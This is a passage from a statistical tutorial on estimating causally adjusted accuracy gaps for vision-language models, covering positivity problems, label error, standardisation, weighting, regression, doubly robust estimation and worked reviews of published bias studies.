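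Merging categories also fills empty cells, but it weakens the adjustment. If the tester merges the two sources in the table, no cell is empty, but the result is just the observed gap of 22 points (87% minus 65%). Merging is safe only if the merged categories are equally difficult or have the same share of aligned examples. Dropping a variable, which *A Causal Research Pipeline and Tutorial for Psychologists and Social Scientists* (2022) lists as an option, has the same effect as merging all of its categories.

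A third option is to restrict the population to photos by passers-by. The gap there is 10 points, and estimating it needs no assumption about the empty cell, but the result covers only 60% of the test set. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) points out that treating such a result as the effect for everyone assumes the effect is the same in the excluded part. The tester should state the restriction in terms of the photos ("photos by passers-by"). *Incremental causal effects* (2021) warns that when an algorithm decides which examples to trim, the quantity being estimated depends on the sample.

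Extrapolating with a regression model keeps the original question but replaces missing data with an assumption. In the usual habitat, the vision-language model is 15 points more accurate on wildlife photographers' pictures than on passers-by's. If the same difference held in unusual settings, accuracy in the empty cell would be 80% and the adjusted gap would be 10 points. But large animals may be easy to recognise anywhere, and if accuracy in the empty cell were 90%, the gap would be 6 points. If it were 65%, the gap would be 16 points. A regression program will fill the cell without warning and may report a narrow confidence interval. *Incremental causal effects* describes this kind of extrapolation as trading high variance for high bias.

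For structural gaps, such as whales in woods, restriction is usually the best choice because nobody needs an adjusted accuracy for those combinations. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) recommends using knowledge of the subject to plan for such gaps in advance, without trying to fix them "by brute force".

### How many examples a cell needs

A cell with very few examples is nearly as bad as an empty one. If the model's true accuracy in a cell is p and the cell has n independent examples, the variance of the measured accuracy is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of this. For a standard error of 3 points at 70% accuracy:

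n = 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03² = 0.21 / 0.0009 ≈ 233

The same precision takes about 278 examples at 50% accuracy and 100 at 90%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many.

Suppose the tester finds ten photos for the empty cell in the table, and accuracy there is about 70%. The standard error of that accuracy is 14.5 points. Wildlife photographers make up 40% of the test set, so this cell alone contributes 0.4 × 14.5 = 5.8 points to the standard error of the interventional accuracy for unusual settings. Adding photos by passers-by, however many, could not bring that standard error below 5.8 points. With 233 photos in the cell, its contribution would fall to 1.2 points.

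A cell needs 233 examples only if the tester wants to report its accuracy separately or if it carries most of the weight in the average. A source that supplied 1% of the test set could have ten photos in a cell and contribute only 0.15 points to the standard error of the average. With 40 equally common groups, six conflicting photos in each would give a standard error of about 3 points for the average, because the sampling errors partly cancel. It makes sense to spend the collection budget on common groups in which one value of B is rare.

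### Existing annotations

The easiest labels to get are those a dataset already has. Object boxes, the rectangles annotators draw around objects, give an animal's apparent size as a share of the image. Scene graphs, which list the objects in an image with their attributes and relations, can help identify the setting. Demographic labels are also common. *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models* (Sasse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes CelebA, with 40 attributes for each of about 200,000 faces, and UTKFace, with age, race and sex for more than 20,000.

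A dataset can have good labels and still be a poor test of vision. Sasse and colleagues ran the same questions with and without the images. On PATA, a set of about 5,000 photos labelled for sex, race and age group, adding the image left performance unchanged or lowered it. A gap between groups of PATA photos would therefore be weak evidence about how a model uses their visual features.

The recorded correct answers also contain errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ImageNet's 50,000 validation labels with two later rounds of human labelling. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of images according to the first round and 15.7% according to the second. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in the main analysis got wrong, 61% were mislabelled according to the first round. Very low accuracy in a cell may therefore reflect wrong labels, so the tester should check them before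 attributing the failures to a shortcut.

### People and models as labellers

Human annotators can add labels the dataset lacks, but they disagree on judgement calls. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three researchers independently judged 127 questions, deciding whether a model had made a genuine error or the question was faulty. Pairs of researchers agreed on 86.6% to 92.1% of the questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.74 (kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). By majority vote, the researchers labelled 15.7% of the questions faulty or ambiguous, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The sample deliberately included extra suspect questions, so these figures don't describe the whole benchmark, but the share labelled faulty or ambiguous clearly depended on the labeller.

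VLMs can label images cheaply and do well on some attributes. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) found strong agreement between models on age group, gender and hair colour, and explains many of their disagreements with people as human mistakes. VLM labels for other attributes are much less reliable, and a good average can hide this. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared a VLM with human annotators on generated images. In four of five experiments, the VLM's labels matched each person's about as often as two people's labels matched each other. In the fifth, the VLM labelled 53 of 114 stick-like objects as clear baseball bats when the annotators no longer recognised a bat. Using its labels would have changed that experiment's main result from 87.5% to 37.5%.

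### Automatic attribute discovery

Some recent methods look for candidate attributes as well as labelling them. MAVias first runs an image tagger, a model that lists what it detects in a photo, with a vocabulary of 4,585 words. GPT-4o then sorts the tags into those that help define the correct class and those that do not, such as "forest" for a car. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, 96.1% of the tags GPT-4o selected were right according to a manual sorting (precision), and it selected 79.0% of the right tags (recall). Precision and recall were 81.8% and 75.0% on CelebA, and 89.2% and 71.7% on UrbanCars. These figures cover only the sorting and do not include the tagger's mistakes.

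Labels can also come from image captions. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, group similar noun phrases from captions and count a feature as present when the caption mentions it. Captions leave out much of what is in a picture, and for 20 features in the photo dataset MS-COCO, these labels had an average correlation of only 0.545 with the dataset's own object labels. The method was better at finding which features occur together across the dataset, and those results had a correlation of 0.781 with results from the object labels. Both estimates have wide confidence intervals. The results suggest using captions to find possible confounders but not to label individual photos for adjustment.

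In *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues work without a labelled test set. A language model proposes attributes and writes captions such as "a photo of a birdhouse in a garden". A search then finds 20 images for each caption, which serves as their label. On CelebA, the method detected between 10.8% and 12.3% of the accuracy differences found with human labels, and reported another 6.9% to 7.8% with the wrong sign. On ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet's validation set with 16 labelled factors, it reported the right sign about as often as the wrong one. Guimard and colleagues note that imperfect matching between the wording of proposed and annotated attributes affects these rates.

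Automatic discovery is therefore useful for listing candidate variables, but its labels are too unreliable to use in the adjustment formula without checking.

### When the labeller and the tested model share mistakes

A labelling model can distort the results more than its error rate suggests if it fails on the same photos as the model under test. Suppose both tend to call a fox in a car park a dog. A tester who treats the labelling model's answers as correct will score these shared mistakes as successes, and the gap will look too small. Shared mistakes about B or a confounder make the label errors correlate with the tested model's failures, which can bias the estimate in either direction.

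Such overlap in errors is common, at least for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Using a labeller from another company helps, but choosing a stronger labeller does not necessarily make its errors more independent.

Majority voting among models is a weak safeguard. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judging text provided about as much independent information as 2.2 models with unrelated errors. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

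Checking only the cases where two models disagree misses the errors that both models make. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) describes an audit in which a second model checked 1,000 image-caption pairs. People reviewed the 78 disagreements and found 23 real errors, for an estimated error rate of 2.3%. Nobody reviewed the other 922 pairs, where both models could have been wrong, so the true rate may well be higher.

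### A double-labelled sample

To estimate the labelling error, the tester can have people relabel a random part of the test set:

1. Divide the examples by B, by the label to be checked and by whether the tested model answered correctly. Draw examples at random from every group, including those where all the labels agree, and record what share of each group was drawn.
2. Have two people label each example independently, without seeing the existing label or any model's answer. Give them a "cannot tell" option, and mix in some examples whose true label is known.
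3. Ask a third person to settle disagreements. Report how often the first two agreed and how many examples remained unclear.
4. Compare the original labels with the settled ones. For a label such as "small animal", calculate the sensitivity (the share of small animals labelled small) and the false-positive rate (the share of other animals labelled small). Weight the examples so that groups sampled more heavily do not count for more.
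5. Repeat the comparison separately for aligned and conflicting examples, and for the tested model's right and wrong answers. A clear difference between right and wrong answers is a warning of shared mistakes.

The second step includes examples with known answers to check the annotators' accuracy. On such examples, Guo's annotator rejected no correct labels but missed 4 of the 14 wrong ones, so even careful human labelling can understate the error rate.

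The sample must contain enough examples of the rarer category. If 10% of animals are small, a simple random sample of 500 photos contains about 50 small ones, and an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Adding photos of animals originally labelled small helps, but the tester still needs many photos without that label to find small animals that the labeller missed.

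The tester can use these rates to correct the measured share of small animals. If q is the share labelled small, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the corrected share is (q − f)/(s − f). For q = 25%, s = 85% and f = 10%, it is 20%. Mohammad and Younis use this formula to estimate how often a cue misleads. They measure their detectors' error rates on between 650 and 1,200 labelled items. The formula corrects the share but doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

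Error rates from another dataset are a poor substitute for labelling the test set. On DASH-B, a set of web images chosen because they make VLMs report absent objects, Mohammad and Younis's original detector put the share of misleading questions at 22% to 29%, but the true share was about half. A different detector, calibrated on labelled DASH-B images, gave 47% to 52%. Guo had a similar problem when using two VLM judges to check the labels in ImageNet-A, a collection of photos that an older classifier got wrong. After correction with error rates from other ImageNet images, the judges' results implied that at most 3% of the labels were wrong. A human annotator found that 10% were, and the two judges had jointly caught only one of those errors.

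## Calculating the adjusted accuracy and its uncertainty

The animal example is small enough to work through by hand, here with invented numbers. Of the 1,000 test photos, half show an animal in its usual habitat and half in an unusual setting. Size is the only variable the tester needs to adjust for.

| Size | Usual habitat (aligned) | Unusual setting (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 photos, 90% correct | 100 photos, 80% correct |
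| Small | 100 photos, 60% correct | 400 photos, 50% correct |

The model names 360 + 60 = 420 of the 500 aligned photos correctly, which is 84%. It names 80 + 200 = 280 of the 500 conflicting photos correctly, which is 56%. The observed gap is 28 points, but the gap between photos with animals of the same size is only 10. The other 18 points come from the mix of sizes. The model is 30 points more accurate on large animals in both columns, and large animals make up 80% of the aligned photos but only 20% of the conflicting ones, which adds (0.8 − 0.2) × 30 = 18 points.

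### Standardisation

Standardisation applies the adjustment formula directly. Half of all the photos show large animals, so each size gets a weight of 0.5 in both averages:

aligned: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

conflicting: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

The adjusted gap is 10 points. If size is a sufficient adjustment set, 75% and 65% estimate the two interventional accuracies.

### Inverse probability weighting

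Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer by counting some photos more than others. Each photo's weight is 1 divided by the probability of its B value given the animal's size. Of the 500 large animals, 400 are in their usual habitat, so the probability is 0.8 and each of those photos gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Only 100 of the 500 small animals are in their usual habitat, so each of those photos gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The conflicting photos get weights of 5 for large animals and 1.25 for small ones.

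aligned: (360 × 1.25 + 60 × 5) / (400 × 1.25 + 100 × 5) = 750 / 1,000 = 75%

conflicting: (80 × 5 + 200 × 1.25) / (100 × 5 + 400 × 1.25) = 650 / 1,000 = 65%

Each aligned photo of a small animal counts as five, representing itself and four conflicting photos of small animals. After weighting, the aligned and conflicting groups each contain the equivalent of 500 large and 500 small animals, so they have the same mix of sizes.

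The agreement is not a coincidence. Write 1(B=b) for a variable that equals 1 when B has the value b and 0 otherwise. The weighted average is then:

E[1(B=b) S / P(B=b | Z)] = Σ_z P(S=1 | B=b, Z=z) P(B=b | Z=z) P(Z=z) / P(B=b | Z=z)

The probability of B cancels, which leaves the adjustment formula. The two methods agree exactly only when the tester calculates every probability by counting (Hernán and Robins, 2020, *Causal Inference*). With many confounders, the tester has to estimate P(B=b | Z) with a statistical model. The estimated probability of one chosen value, such as "aligned", is called the propensity score. With estimated probabilities, the weights in a group may not add up to the size of the test set, so it is safer to divide by their actual sum, as above, which keeps the estimated accuracy between 0% and 100%.

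### The standard error and the effective sample size

Each cell has a weight of 0.5 in its average, so it contributes 0.5² times its variance, p(1 − p)/n:

aligned: 0.25 × (0.9 × 0.1/400 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.000656

conflicting: 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.000556

The standard error of the adjusted gap is the square root of the sum, which is 0.035, or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 3.5, or about 3 to 17 points. The observed gap has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the adjusted estimate is somewhat less precise. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the causal graph.

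Most of the aligned group's uncertainty comes from its 100 small animals, which supply half of the average. The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted photos. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) gives the usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish. In terms of the raw weights w, it is:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (400 × 1.25² + 100 × 5²) = 1,000,000 / 3,125 = 320

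The 500 aligned photos and the 500 conflicting photos therefore each give about as much precision as 320 equally weighted ones. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey samples, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Here they are related, because the small aligned animals have both larger weights and lower accuracy, so the figure of 320 is an approximation. Using it for each group gives a standard error of 3.6 points for the gap, so the approximation introduces little error in this case.

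A more serious mistake is to let software treat the weights as counts. The weighted groups then appear to contain 1,000 photos each, twice as many as they do, and the standard error comes out at 2.0 points. Hernán and Robins suggest using either a robust variance estimator or a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on resampled data. Most statistical packages include the robust estimator, which tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide.

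### Gaps within each size

The gap in the example is 10 points for both large and small animals. A second model could have the same accuracy on aligned photos, but 86% on large animals in conflicting photos and 44% on small ones. Its adjusted accuracies would still be 75% and 65%, but its gap would be 4 points for large animals and 16 for small ones, which would suggest that it relies on the habitat mostly when the animal is hard to make out.

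An average can even hide opposite effects that cancel out. In an invented example from Hernán and Robins, a heart transplant raises women's risk of death from 40% to 60% and lowers men's from 60% to 40%, and the average effect is zero. A tester should therefore report the gap for each size alongside the overall figure.

These separate gaps are noisy because the groups are small. For the second model, the standard errors are 3.8 points for large animals and 5.5 for small ones. The difference between the two gaps is 12 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 25, so the data don't rule out equal gaps. If the tester had good reason to think the gaps were equal, pooling them with more weight on the more precise one would give a narrower interval. If the gaps differ, the pooled figure is an average with arbitrary weights.

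### Matching

Matching makes the groups comparable by pairing photos. In the example, the tester can pair each of the 100 large conflicting photos with a randomly chosen large aligned one, and each of the 100 small aligned photos with a randomly chosen small conflicting one. Accuracy on the 200 pairs is then 75% for aligned photos and 65% for conflicting ones, apart from random variation in which photos are chosen. The method is easy to explain, but here it discards 600 photos and raises the standard error to 4.3 points.

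These pairs happen to have the same mix of sizes as the whole test set, but matched pairs usually don't. A tester who finds a conflicting partner for every aligned photo, reusing photos where necessary, gets a matched set in which 80% of the animals are large. For the second model, the gap in that set is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4 points. Finding an aligned partner for every conflicting photo instead gives 13.6 points. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different populations, and both differ from the 10-point gap for the whole test set. In an invented example with 20 heart patients, Hernán and Robins likewise obtain four ratios for the effect of a transplant on the risk of high blood pressure: 0.8 for all the patients, 2.0 for those in non-critical condition, 0.5 for those in critical condition, and 1.0 for those who had no transplant.

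When size is measured continuously, few photos match exactly, so the tester has to accept near matches. If the limit on the size difference is loose, paired photos still differ in size, but a strict limit discards photos and widens the interval. Matching on the propensity score is easier when there are many confounders, but it makes the retained set hard to describe, because photos with the same score can show different species at different sizes.

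Matching is most useful when good matches are plentiful and people will look at the pairs. Otherwise, standardisation uses the data better. Someone who sees 50 pairs side by side may notice that the conflicting photos are also blurrier, which would reveal a path missing from the graph.

### Outcome regression

Outcome regression replaces the cell accuracies with predictions from a model of correctness. Because S is either 0 or 1, the usual choice is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. With B coded as 1 for aligned and L as 1 for large:

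log[p / (1 − p)] = α + βB + γL + δBL

Here p is P(S=1 | B, L), and the product term BL allows the effect of habitat to depend on size. The tester then:

1. fits the model to the real data;
2. makes a copy of the test set in which B is "aligned" in every row and everything else is unchanged, and predicts p for each row;
3. averages the 1,000 predictions, which gives the interventional accuracy for B=aligned;
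4. does the same with "conflicting" in every row, and subtracts.

With the product term, the model reproduces the four cell accuracies exactly, so the averages are 75% and 65%. Averaging over the real photos weights each size by how common it is, so the tester doesn't have to estimate those frequencies separately. *A simulation study of regression approaches for estimating risk ratios* gives formulas for the same averages, but divides one by the other to get a risk ratio. A tester who wants the adjusted gap would subtract instead.

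The coefficient β is a log odds ratio, not a difference in accuracy. For large animals, accuracy is 90% in the usual habitat and 80% elsewhere, so the odds of a correct answer are 9 and 4, a ratio of 2.25. For small animals, accuracy is 60% and 50%, so the odds are 1.5 and 1, a ratio of 1.5. Accuracy differs by 10 points in both cases, but the log odds ratios are 0.81 and 0.41.

Without the product term, the regression has to use one odds ratio for both animal sizes. In the example, that odds ratio is about 1.74, with a coefficient of 0.55. These numbers describe odds, so they do not mean that the gap is 55 points or that the vision-language model is 74% more accurate. Averaging the regression's predictions gives accuracies of 76.0% and 66.0%. The gap is still 10 points only because the photo counts in the table are symmetrical. The regression predicts gaps of 6.5 points for large animals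 and 13.5 points for small ones, and both are wrong.

Odds ratios are also noncollapsible. Hernán and Robins describe a randomised comparison, with no confounding, in which the odds ratio is 6 among men and 6 among women but 5.4 for everyone together. A logistic coefficient can therefore change when the tester adds size to the model, even if size is not a source of bias. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* explains that differences in probability do not behave this way. Because of noncollapsibility, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) warn in *Making apples from oranges* against using "conditional" and "adjusted" as synonyms. A coefficient for animals of a given size is conditional on size. To get an adjusted figure for the whole test set, the tester has to average the predicted probabilities, since averaging the odds ratios would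 give a different result.

Regression is the practical choice when confounders are continuous or numerous. It mainly assumes that the model has roughly the right form, including any product terms that matter. When few photos have one of the B values, regression usually gives smaller standard errors than weighting, but extrapolation may bias its estimates.

### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting depends on a model of B, and regression depends on a model of S. A doubly robust estimator uses both and needs only one of them to be right. One common version starts with the regression predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors:

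accuracy for b = (1/n) Σ_i [m_b(Z_i) + 1(B_i=b) (S_i − m_b(Z_i)) / P(B=b | Z_i)]

The sum runs over all n photos, and m_b(Z_i) is the predicted accuracy for photo i with B set to b.

The example shows why this works. Suppose the regression leaves out size and predicts 84% for every aligned photo. Actual accuracy is 6 points higher for large animals and 24 points lower for small ones. With the correct weights, the correction is (400 × 0.06 × 1.25 − 100 × 0.24 × 5) / 1,000 = −0.09, which lowers the estimate to 75%. If the regression is right but the tester wrongly gives every photo a weight of 2, the prediction errors average zero within each size, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still 75%. If both models leave out size, the estimate is 84%, the same as the unadjusted accuracy.

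In another version, which is simpler to run, the tester calculates the weights, fits a weighted logistic regression and averages its predictions as before. *G-computation and doubly robust standardisation for continuous-time data* (2020) uses this procedure. According to *Inverse probability of treatment weighting with generalized linear outcome models* (2023), logistic regression keeps the double protection for yes-or-no outcomes, but similar models such as probit regression generally do not. When both models are correct, the procedure is also as precise as a method of this kind can be in large samples.

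Double robustness does not protect against a confounder that neither model includes. With only two sizes it also adds nothing, since standardisation is already exact. It is useful when the tester has to model several confounders and is unsure of both models. Hernán and Robins recommend it wherever possible. They also suggest running weighting and standardisation separately, because a large disagreement would show that at least one model is badly wrong. In their data on 1,566 smokers, those who quit gained 2.5 kg more than those who did not. After adjustment for nine variables, both methods gave an estimated effect of 3.5 kg.

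### Many strata and extreme weights

Three confounders can be enough to make counting impractical. Five sources, 20 species and three sizes make 300 strata, or 600 cells once each is split by B, so a test set of 1,000 photos averages fewer than two per cell. In the smoking data, Hernán and Robins calculate that the nine variables would produce over two million strata even after coarse grouping. Weighting has the same problem, because its probabilities also need a model. *Nonparametric inverse probability weighted estimators based on the highly adaptive lasso* (Ertefaie, 2020) lists dependence on a correct model, inefficiency and difficulty with many variables as known weaknesses of weighting, and proposes estimating the weights with a more flexible regression.

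Weights become extreme when a photo has an unlikely value of B. If only 2% of photos like it are aligned, an aligned one gets a weight of 50. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026), a study of students' coursework, shows the effect on real data. Only 196 of its 1,820 students were in the comparison group, and the largest weight was 38.64. Weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 510 overall and 134 in the comparison group. The weights also didn't fully balance the groups. The difference in the share of women fell from 0.307 to 0.116 standard deviations, still above the common threshold of 0.1.

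The first step is to look at the photos with the largest weights. Some may be labelling errors, since an animal wrongly marked as aligned gets a very large weight when nearly everything else in its stratum is conflicting. Capping the weights is a common remedy, but it undoes part of the adjustment. With a cap of 3 in the animal example, the accuracies become 78.75% and 61.25%, and the gap rises from 10 points to 17.5. Trimming, which drops photos with extreme propensity scores, changes the population instead. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) criticises both remedies for relying on thresholds the analyst chooses.

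It favours overlap weights, which weight each photo by its probability of having the other value of B. An aligned photo that had a 2% chance of being aligned gets a weight of 0.98, and no weight can exceed 1. In the coursework study, overlap weights raised the effective sample size to about 650 and left almost no measured imbalance. They also change the question, because the result now mainly describes the kinds of photo often found with either value of B. That may be a reasonable population to study, but the tester has to report the change.

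Rescaling the weights or switching to regression can conceal the problem. Multiplying the weights in each group by a constant makes the largest one look smaller without improving precision. In the smoking data, this cut the maximum from 16.7 to 4.3 and left the estimate unchanged. Regression still weights the data, but implicitly, so the weights aren't visible. In an example from *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference*, an ordinary linear regression had an effective sample size of only 48% of the control group.

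### Several questions about one image

The standard errors so far assume that examples are independent. But VLM benchmarks often ask several questions about one image, and a model that misreads the image may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much this kind of grouping matters for language models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, accounting for the grouping about tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

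The simplest remedy for an adjusted gap is to bootstrap by image:

1. Draw images at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set, keeping all the questions about each image together. An image drawn twice counts twice.
2. Repeat the entire calculation on this new sample, including any models for the weights or for correctness.
3. Do this about 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the resulting gaps is the standard error.

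This usually widens the interval when the shortcut is in the image, because all the questions about a photo share the same background. When the shortcut is in the text, one image may have both aligned and conflicting questions, in which case its difficulty partly cancels out of the gap. The bootstrap handles both cases, but it can fail in thin strata because a cell with three independent photos will be missing from about 5% of the resamples. If many resamples have missing cells, the tester should use fewer strata or a regression.

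Asking a generative model each question several times also reduces the variance of the accuracy, because the model's answers vary by chance. The tester should average the scores of the answers to each question and treat the average as one score. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero also removes the randomness, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study.

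Existing software can do much of this calculation. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes paired and clustered intervals for model evaluations, and Hernán and Robins publish free code for standardisation and weighting.

### Comparing models

Two models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, so the difference between them can be measured more precisely. Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question. To compare adjusted gaps, the tester can apply the same standardisation to these differences, or use the same bootstrap samples for both models. If each gap has a standard error of 3.5 points and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is 3.5 points, compared with 4.9 if they are treated as independent.

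Models must also be compared on the same population. The two models in the example have equal adjusted gaps on the original test set. If the second is tested on a collection where 80% of the animals are small, its adjusted gap is 13.6 points, and it appears to rely more on the habitat than the first does. Standardising both models to one stated mix of sizes removes this difference. Dropping replies that a program cannot read creates the same problem within a single benchmark, because each model is then scored on a different set of photos.

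## Adjusted estimates in published studies

No published study appears to report a fully adjusted accuracy for a VLM on natural test data. A few come close by holding one or two other variables constant, and some older studies of other kinds of models adjusted more fully.

### VLMs on natural test data

Most papers that apply the backdoor formula to VLMs use it to build a new model rather than to adjust the accuracy of a frozen one. *Dual Causal Inference* (2026), a typical example, describes a network that answers questions about medical images, averaging over a stored set of visual and textual confounders as it computes each answer.

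The difficulty of labelling is probably one reason adjusted accuracies are so rare. Hirota notes that colour and background are hard to annotate fully and hard to balance between genders. He recommends reporting each bias score with a test of how much the score changes when features unrelated to gender change.

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct application in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. They tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. In place of a shortcut variable, they recorded whether a photo had a quality problem such as blur, bad framing or rotation. GPT-4.1, the best of the four, was 98% accurate on photos without such problems and 75% accurate on photos with them, an unadjusted gap of 23 points. Its accuracy was 69% on photos with several problems.

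The product could confound this comparison. The rounded label on a can is hard to read in any photo, and a can may also be hard for someone who can't see it to photograph well. Garg and colleagues therefore fitted regressions that included both the quality problems and the content of the photo. All four models were sensitive to quality problems, and also did worse on rounded labels and nutrition facts panels. A tester could average the predictions of such a regression to get an adjusted gap.

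Even then, the result would not measure reliance on a shortcut, because blur makes a soup can harder to identify without pointing to a particular wrong product.

*HaloProbe* (2026) shows that a pooled comparison can mislead on real VLM data. VLM captions sometimes mention objects that are not in the image, and researchers have used the model's attention, the weight it gives to parts of the image while writing a word, to detect these errors. Averaged over all mentions, attention differs between real and invented objects. But invented objects are more likely to be first mentions, and the difference largely disappears when first mentions and repeats are compared separately. The outcome is attention rather than accuracy, so the result is not evidence about a shortcut's effect on correctness.

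### Language bias in five VLMs

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) has the right kind of outcome and a variable close to B. The researchers gave VLMs a photo and a caption with one word missing. In one example, the caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the photo shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. A model that relies on the text may answer "volleyball".

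Their first variable is the linguistic prior. The researchers run the VLM on the caption without the photo and compare the probabilities of two words:

linguistic prior = P(text-only answer) / [P(text-only answer) + P(correct answer)]

If the text-only answer is the model's most probable word, the score is at least 0.5. It equals 0.5 when the text-only answer is correct, because the two probabilities are then the same, and it approaches 1 when the model gives a wrong word a much higher probability than the correct one. The score is therefore a graded version of B, with high values for conflicting examples. It is the same for all aligned examples, however strongly the caption suggests the correct word.

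The second variable is cross-modal coverage, the share of the relevant visual facts that the caption already states. Human annotators pick the facts relevant to the missing word, starting from a list written by a language model. In one example they chose five facts, including a woman holding a baby and a marker pen. The caption stated four of them, so its coverage was 0.8.

Fang and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression of correctness on both variables, using the same 2,839 items for each model:

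| Model | Coefficient for coverage | Coefficient for prior | Odds multiplier when the prior rises from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.409 | −1.740 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.209 | −1.910 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.080 | −1.609 | 0.45 |
| OneVision 1.5 4B | 1.165 | −3.012 | 0.22 |
| OneVision 1.5 8B | 1.082 | −3.713 | 0.16 |

All the coefficients are statistically significant except the one for coverage in Qwen2.5-VL. The last column is calculated from the coefficients, assuming that both scores entered the regression on their original scales. Each coefficient is the change in the log odds of a correct answer when its variable rises by 1 and the other stays fixed. The prior can rise by only 0.5, so for Gemma 3 4B the largest change in log odds is −0.87, which multiplies the odds by 0.42.

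The same odds multiplier can change accuracy by very different amounts, depending on the starting accuracy. If Gemma 3 4B would be right 80% of the time at a prior of 0.5, it would be right 63% of the time at a prior near 1. If it started at 95%, it would fall only to 89%. For coverage, stating one more of five relevant facts raises Gemma 3 4B's odds of being right by about a third.

The coefficients are also a poor way to rank the models. Each model's prior comes from its own text-only probabilities, so a caption that strongly misleads one model may barely mislead another. OneVision 1.5 8B does not necessarily rely on text twice as much as Gemma 3 4B, even though its coefficient is about twice as large.

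Coverage is a sensible variable to adjust for. A more detailed caption can change which word the text suggests and can also make the blank easier to fill, and the level of detail is settled before the model answers. But adjusting for it leaves other backdoor paths open, such as this one:

linguistic prior ← rarity of the correct word → S

A model that sees only the caption gives a rare word a low probability, which pushes the prior towards 1. The model may also be worse at recognising rare objects in photos, in which case rare words would make the prior look more harmful than it is. Colours could have the opposite effect. A caption seldom reveals the colour of a man's shirt, so the text-only answer is often wrong, but the colour is usually easy to see. To support a causal reading, the regression would need to include at least the correct word or its frequency, the type of word, and a measure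 of how visible the object is.

Fang and colleagues describe the coefficients as associations, and a regression on these two variables cannot support a stronger claim. The published table gives coefficients only from the joint regression, so readers cannot see how much adjusting for coverage changed the coefficient for the prior.

In a second comparison, the researchers tried to hold perception constant. They asked each model yes-or-no questions about the photo, such as whether the women were playing volleyball, and kept only the items where it answered all of them correctly. On these items, all five models were 1.8 to 7.8 points less accurate at completing the caption when the prior was at least 0.99. These differences are imprecise. Gemma 3 12B, which had by far the most items, scored 94.1% on 185 items with lower priors and 92.3% on 750 with higher ones, and the 95% interval for that drop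 runs from about −2 to 6 points. The 7.8-point drop for OneVision 1.5 4B comes from one error in 43 lower-prior items and ten errors in 99 higher-prior items.

Keeping only these items may also hide part of the effect. A model biased toward beach volleyball may wrongly answer that the women are playing it, which removes the item from the comparison. The bias partly determines the yes-or-no answers, so they do not belong in an adjustment set for its total effect. Fang and colleagues also found captions where rewording changed the model's answer, but they chose these examples to show that such changes can happen, not to estimate how often they do.

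### Gender gaps and weak spatial reasoning

A bias score can also depend on whether the model can do the task. Darur, Gouravarapu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Improving Bias Metrics in Vision-Language Models by Addressing Inherent Model Disabilities*, using 230 photos from VisoGender, a benchmark of people at work. Each photo shows a man and a woman, such as a doctor and a patient. The model has to choose between "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient", so it must work out which person is the doctor. The equivalent of B is the worker's perceived gender, and the gap is accuracy for male workers minus accuracy for female workers.

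Darur and colleagues suspected that weak spatial reasoning distorted this gap. They gave the models help in two ways, by adding the worker's position to the caption ("the doctor on the left") or by drawing a red circle around the worker. The 2024 workshop version of the paper gives these gaps, in percentage points:

| Model | No help | Position in caption | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −37 | −20 | −33 |
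| OpenCLIP, 400M version | −18 | −29 | −24 |
| OpenCLIP, 2B version | −26 | +32 | −30 |
| BLIP2 | −28 | +28 | not tested |
| PaliGemma | +1 | −26 | not tested |

The paper gives OpenCLIP's gap as −32, but the accuracies beside it are 63% for men and 31% for women, so the gap is positive.

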